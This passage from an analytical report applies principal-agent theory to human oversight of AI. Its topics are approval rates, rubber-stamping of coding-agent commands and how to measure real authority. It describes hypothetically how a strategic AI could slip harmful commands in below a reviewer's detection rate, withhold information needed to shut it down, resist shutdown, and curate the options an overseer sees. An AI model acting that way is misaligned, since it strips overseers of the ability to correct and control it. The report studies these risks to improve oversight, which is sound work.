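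Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker AI's advantage. They were more likely to depart from the AI's advice, which helped when the AI was often wrong and hurt when it was always right. A firm with inexperienced recruiters would have less reason to choose a weaker AI.

Recruiters with either of the imperfect AIs were more accurate on average than recruiters without AI, so the experiment gives a firm no reason to abandon its AI. A popular account in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, overstates the result by saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

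The group with no AI was the least accurate, followed by the groups with the 85% AI, the 75% AI and the perfect AI. Accuracy therefore rose, fell and rose again as AI quality increased. The earlier example with a fixed cost of paying attention produces this pattern, but the one with a smooth power cost and a moderate stake does not. Four groups are too few to establish a threshold at which people stop investigating, but the result fits the case in which a deliberately weaker AI is most useful.

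In the experiment, unlike in the model, the recruiters and their client both wanted accurate assessments. Nobody could overrule the recruiters, so the better AI can only have reduced their effort by giving them a good answer to fall back on. The firm could also have let the 85% AI decide alone. The weaker AI is the better choice only if recruiters using it are right more than 85% of the time, or if the firm needs a person to decide for other reasons.

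The experiment also dates from an earlier period of AI. Both imperfect AIs came from a study published in 2020, in which about 400 software engineers wrote algorithms to predict mathematical ability. Two later experiments discussed above, *Bias in the Loop* and the 2026 sepsis study, used other tasks and offer some support for parts of the argument.

### Whether an owner gains by choosing a worse AI

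The case for deliberately using a worse AI requires that a better one makes people work less, that the owner loses more from the reduced effort than she gains from the better AI, and that people believe she will keep using the worse one. Dell'Acqua's results support the first point and, on one of his two measures of accuracy, the second. His experiment did not test the third, because he assigned the AIs himself and recruiters did not have to consider whether the firm had a better one available.

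None of these experiments gave an AI the final decision and measured how much effort people put into investigating when it could overrule them. Athey and colleagues' rule for who should decide depends on comparing that effort with the effort people make when the final decision is theirs. So far, the evidence for this comparison comes from people working under other people. Being overruled by software might hurt less, because no one is using power for their own benefit, or more, because people may think it less legitimate.

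Athey and colleagues also predict that a principal who needs the agent's effort will be more likely to let him decide and will invest less in the AI's reliability. Fehr and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether owners will do this, because most principals in their experiments kept the right to decide even when giving it away would have paid much better. An owner who dislikes losing control may buy the best AI and let it overrule people, even if this lowers her profit.

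The card game could test these points if a program with a known reliability replaced the principal's own research. The experimenters could randomly vary the program's reliability and whether it or the agent decides, then let some principals choose the reliability themselves. They would have to lower the cost of effort, because with the original cost and α at 0.83, a more reliable program would always raise the principal's predicted payoff. If effort cost 15(e/100)², an agent working alone would investigate until certain, and the principal would gain 25 points above the safe 10. Adding a program that had the right to decide and was informed 40% of the time would reduce her predicted gain to 21 points.

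## When the human has the right to decide and the AI has the information

An organisation can also let the AI investigate and propose while a person keeps the right to decide. This reverses the roles in Athey and colleagues' model, so the person is the principal and the AI is the agent, which usually has more information.

Suppose an AI replaces the manager in the hiring example. It screens the applicants and proposes one, but the owner must approve every hire. As in the 1997 model, the owner learns what the applicants are worth with probability E, and the AI learns this with probability e. The AI's favourite is the applicant its training leads it to propose, and that person is worth αB to the owner on average.

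### Approval without knowledge

The owner hires her own favourite if she is informed and otherwise accepts the AI's proposal, as she did the manager's. Aghion and Tirole point out that she accepts it as long as α is positive, which means that the AI's favourite is worth more to her on average than an empty post. The AI therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

A better-informed AI also gives her less reason to investigate. If B = 1 and investigating lowers her payoff by E²/2, she chooses E = 1 − αe. The table uses α = 0.9 and assumes that the AI's e doesn't depend on what she does.

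| AI informed (e) | Owner has real authority | AI has real authority | Post stays empty | Owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.601 |
| 0.80 | 0.280 | 0.576 | 0.144 | 0.759 |
| 0.95 | 0.145 | 0.812 | 0.043 | 0.866 |

The owner has the right to decide in every row, but she controls less and less. Her payoff still rises, because the option the AI prefers is nearly as good for her as her own favourite and takes her no effort to find. So she can benefit from losing real authority, provided she is right about α.

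Suppose e is 0.95 and she believes that α is 0.9 when it is 0.3. Her expected payoff is then 0.378. If she had known the true α, she would have investigated much more, with E at 0.715, and her expected payoff would have been 0.541. She may also take a long time to notice her mistake, because she finds out what the other applicants were worth in only 14.5% of cases.

### When some proposals are very harmful

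An average can hide rare disasters. Consider a programmer who has to approve each command that a coding agent, an AI that writes and runs software, wants to carry out. A harmless command saves her work worth G and a harmful one costs her L. If a fraction q of the commands are harmful and she can't tell which, she should approve them only if

(1 − q)G > qL,

which means that q must be below G/(G + L).

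If G is $1 and L is $10,000, approving every command unread gains her money on average only if fewer than 1 in 10,001 commands are harmful. At 1 in 20,000, she gains about 50 cents per command. At 1 in 5,000, she loses about a dollar per command, so she should refuse everything, which makes the agent useless to her.

In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole mention that an agent might sometimes be able to impose very bad decisions, with α far below zero. They give this as a reason for the principal to keep the right to decide. But this right protects her only if she can recognise those cases or demand proof that a proposal is harmless. Otherwise she can only accept all proposals or refuse them all.

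Her rule also limits only the average harm. If an AI had harmful aims and knew how she decided, it could mix harmful commands with useful ones, keeping the harmful ones just below the critical rate, and she would still approve them all.

### Would an AI learn less or hide what it knows?

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, to an incomplete contract. Designers can't foresee every situation, so the formula will sometimes favour an action they would reject. The AI then has something like the manager's private benefit, even if nobody intended it.

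They applied the 1997 model to AI they described as strongly strategic, which might resist being shut down or manipulate people to keep its original goals. They called this application speculative because they didn't know whether such systems would develop. Like the manager, such an AI would have less reason to learn if a well-informed person could overrule it, so a person who stayed uninformed might encourage it to learn more.

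Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that earlier models of human control usually let the AI predict interventions from people's past behaviour. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that the AI's beliefs about what people know also matter. An AI might therefore withhold the information someone would need to decide whether to switch it off.

The earlier condition for sharing a hint, β > e, shows when this would happen. An AI that gets 90% of its best payoff from her choice would share the hint if it were informed half the time. If it were informed 95% of the time, it would withhold the hint, because it would nearly always get its way if she stayed ignorant. So the more often a strategic AI is informed, the closer its aims must be to hers before it gains from informing her.

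With such an AI, advising the owner to remain uninformed is a mistake. If e is already 0.95, extra effort by the AI can add at most 0.05αB to the owner's payoff, while an uninformed owner cannot spot harmful proposals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognise this trade-off and ask whether people could have information about an AI's performance that the AI would ignore.

They also suggest that an AI's willingness to ask for human input could show how well its aims match people's. If the owner replaces the AI's choice with her own, the AI loses (1 − β)b, which is small when β is high, so a well-aligned AI has less to lose by asking. But counting its requests isn't enough to judge its alignment, because a badly aligned AI could ask about matters on which it expects agreement and act alone on the rest.

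### Does an AI have anything like effort?

These arguments assume that the AI must give something up to learn, as a manager gives up an evening to read references. But an AI has no free time to lose, and in Athey and colleagues' model it gives up nothing to investigate.

Training can nevertheless give an AI stronger or weaker reasons to learn, as Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, show with AI that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. During training, such a system adjusts itself to reduce its loss, a score that penalises mistakes. If missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, engineers may weight cases of pneumonia 99 times as heavily in that score. Suppose an X-ray indicates a probability q of pneumonia. With a standard logarithmic loss, the weighting leads the AI to report

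99q/(99q + 1 − q)

instead of q. It reports 1% as 50%, 10% as 92% and 50% as 99%. If it raises the alarm above 50%, it does so whenever the true probability exceeds 1%, which is correct given the costs. But it gains little from learning to tell a 10% case from a 50% case, because it reports over 90% for both.

Autor and colleagues compared this method with training the AI without the weights and then applying them to its finished predictions. The AI trained without weights had a lower weighted loss at every stage of every run. They found the same advantage with a different type of network on a standard image-recognition test. They conclude that the weights gave the AI the right incentive to choose but a weaker incentive to learn.

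This resembles the loss of initiative in the 1997 model, but here the AI learns less because of the engineers' scoring method, not because a knowledgeable person might overrule it. Autor and colleagues describe the AI as if it first forms beliefs and then chooses a prediction, though they acknowledge that it need not work this way.

A developer could reproduce Aghion and Tirole's effect by rewarding an AI only when a person uses its proposal and penalizing it for the computing time it spends investigating. The AI's effort would then satisfy the manager's condition, (1 − E)b = g′(e), and would fall as the person learned more. The developer could avoid this by training the AI on cases with known answers and rewarding correct findings whether or not anyone used them. An employer can rarely reward a hiring manager this way.

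The X-ray result also suggests a way to divide authority. If the AI reports its unweighted probability, the hospital can choose the probability at which doctors treat a patient. The hospital then controls how many false alarms it accepts for each missed case, even if none of its staff can read the X-rays as well as the AI.

### How to measure real authority

A contract or a settings file can show who has formal authority, but real authority is harder to observe. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, handing out questionnaires, checking whom decisions benefit, and finding out whose favour people in the organisation seek. They also think the number of subordinates per superior is informative.

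Overruling is the easiest of these to count for an AI, but the count is ambiguous. In the simpler case with two serious options, where α is the probability of agreement, the overseer rejects a proposal only if she is informed and disagrees. Her approval rate is therefore

1 − E(1 − α).

The table gives three overseers who each approve 97% of proposals.

| Proposals on which she is informed | Proposals she would agree with if informed | Approval rate |
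|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 97% |
| 30% | 90% | 97% |
| 5% | 40% | 97% |

The overseer in the top row knows enough to decide every case and nearly always agrees with the AI. The one in the bottom row approves 95% of proposals without knowing enough to judge them, and would reject most of them if she knew more. So a high approval rate is compatible with full human control and with almost none. A rejection rate is more useful because it sets a minimum for E. If uninformed people never reject anything, someone who rejects 39% of proposals must be informed about at least 39% of them. The restaurant inspectors and hiring managers discussed earlier show that this assumption can fail.

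As with human subordinates, the count also misses proposals that the AI never makes, for instance because developers have trained it on people's approval. One way to check is to give the AI the same tasks twice, telling it once that an expert will review its proposals and once that nobody will. If the proposals differ, the prospect of review affects them.

It is harder to disguise whom the decisions favour. To check, the firm could ask an experienced person to study a random sample of approved proposals without time pressure and say what she would have chosen. If her choices would have served the firm much better, the AI has been getting the decisions it prefers at the firm's expense, whatever the approval rate.

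### Approval rates for coding agents

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of this coding agent approve 97% of its requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. If they reject only what they understand, they are informed about at least 39% of plans, but perhaps as few as 3% of individual actions. This makes sense, because a user usually knows what she wants to build but may not know what a particular command will do.

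Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests are probably safe and routine, but suspects that many users approve them by reflex. Its earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls this approval fatigue.

A better test is to plant a proposal that people should reject, as in the sentinel tasks described earlier. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They rejected about 17% of such commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits Aghion and Tirole's point about overload. An automated AI check blocked 89% of the same commands.

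The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they were not working on their own projects. People with their own data at stake might be more careful. Anthropic was also explaining why it was about to make the automated check the default. Even so, the experiment is much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than the 97% approval rate, because everyone should have rejected the planted command.

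An agent can be worth using at one of the two catch rates but not at the other. If a check catches a share d of harmful commands, each command is worth (1 − q)G − q(1 − d)L on average. The table again uses G = $1 and L = $10,000, and leaves out checking time and harmless commands that the check blocks.

| Harmful commands | Approve everything | Check catches 13.6% | Check catches 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
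| 1 in 20,000 | $0.50 | $0.57 | $0.94 |
| 1 in 5,000 | −$1.00 | −$0.73 | $0.78 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −$9.00 | −$7.64 | −$0.10 |

At 1 in 5,000, the agent would be a liability with the testers' level of attention but worth using with the automated check. At 1 in 1,000, neither would make it worth using.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

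With the automated check, an AI has formal authority over most individual commands. The user still has the right to switch the check off, add rules and stop the agent. Approval rates don't show how often people use such rights. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier Anthropic study, found that experienced users let the agent run without manual approval more often than new users, but also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. A user who does this has an approval rate of 100% but may still watch closely and step in when something goes wrong.

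In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. They also distinguish people who correct single outputs from those who look for patterns over days or weeks and then redesign or retrain the system. An organisation can therefore lose real authority over individual decisions but keep it over how the AI makes them.

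Aghion and Tirole describe a growing view among legal specialists that the fewer activities a parent company or director oversees, the more liable courts should hold them for harm to others, because they have more real control. By the same reasoning, someone who approves hundreds of commands a day should bear less of the blame for a bad one.

### Choosing what the overseer sees

An overseer can examine every proposal carefully and still have little control. Suppose ten people apply for the vacancy and the AI shows the owner three. Its favourite is worth 60 to her, and the other two are worth 20 and 10. She learns exactly what all three are worth and hires the best, so the AI gets its favourite, even though one of the seven applicants she never saw was worth 100 to her.

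To discover this, she would have to look at a random sample of the applicants the AI left out, or search for applicants herself. Planted errors wouldn't reveal it, because she would reject any bad applicant among the three.

Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, make the same point about research, where an AI may choose which hypotheses and evidence a scientist sees. They argue that human approval risks becoming a formality unless the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks and override the recommendation in practice. They add that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI, so providing them doesn't make approval substantive.

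The company that sells the AI may also have some of the real authority. *Behavioural feasible set* examines how the training that makes a commercial model safe and honest limits the recommendations it can give. A firm using the model can change its instructions, but not this training. The study compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after the training on 20 business dilemmas with two options each. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. When the model ranked groups such as customers and employees, the training also changed whose interests it put first.

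Leading commercial models were at least as rigid. The evidence about them is less direct, because the study could not compare them with untrained versions. Some rigidity is desirable, since the limits that block legitimate recommendations also block harmful ones. But even if a manager can reject any recommendation, she has less control than her right to decide suggests if she cannot get the AI to argue for the alternative.

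### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence and to guide the company's models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

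These two rules are about formal authority. If AIs follow them, a person can stop an AI or refuse its proposal, and the AI will not try to get around her decision. This is valuable because every model in this report assumes that whoever has the right to decide can use it.

But an owner who knew nothing about the applicants would sign whatever the AI proposed, even if it accepted every refusal and shut down on request. To give people real authority as well, Microsoft would have to ensure that they can find out enough, including about options the AI didn't show them, to refuse for good reasons.

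### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that many people at Anthropic think humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. The article cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supporting giving AI life-critical decisions, though he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

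Amodei called it absurd to suggest that people should surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposed letting AI govern but had mixed views on letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling AI governance "a terrible idea". Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

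Amodei, Wang and Altman all want people to keep the right to govern, so the two sides are closer on formal authority than they appear in headlines. They may still differ over particular tasks. For example, if a self-driving car doesn't let its passenger take the wheel, the AI has formal authority over the driving. People usually justify this by arguing that the AI drives more safely.

The right to govern doesn't guarantee real authority. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes Altman's warning to the United Nations Security Council that AI could make decisions people "no longer understand or control". Castro also cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science. If that happened, parliaments could keep all their powers and still have to approve whatever the AI proposed, even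 if nobody had decided to hand over control.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks offers only partial protection, because people govern with information that others prepare for them. The distinction works best where the people governing can verify the results. A regulator can judge a new cancer drug from clinical trials without knowing how the AI designed it, and accident statistics can show whether self-driving cars are safe. If an AI drafts a budget, estimates its effects and selects the alternatives, legislators have much less independent evidence for judging it.

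Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Planting errors and reviewing samples of discarded options could test both that charge and Anthropic's own claims. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September. Whether the company's engineers still control that code depends on how many bad changes they would catch.
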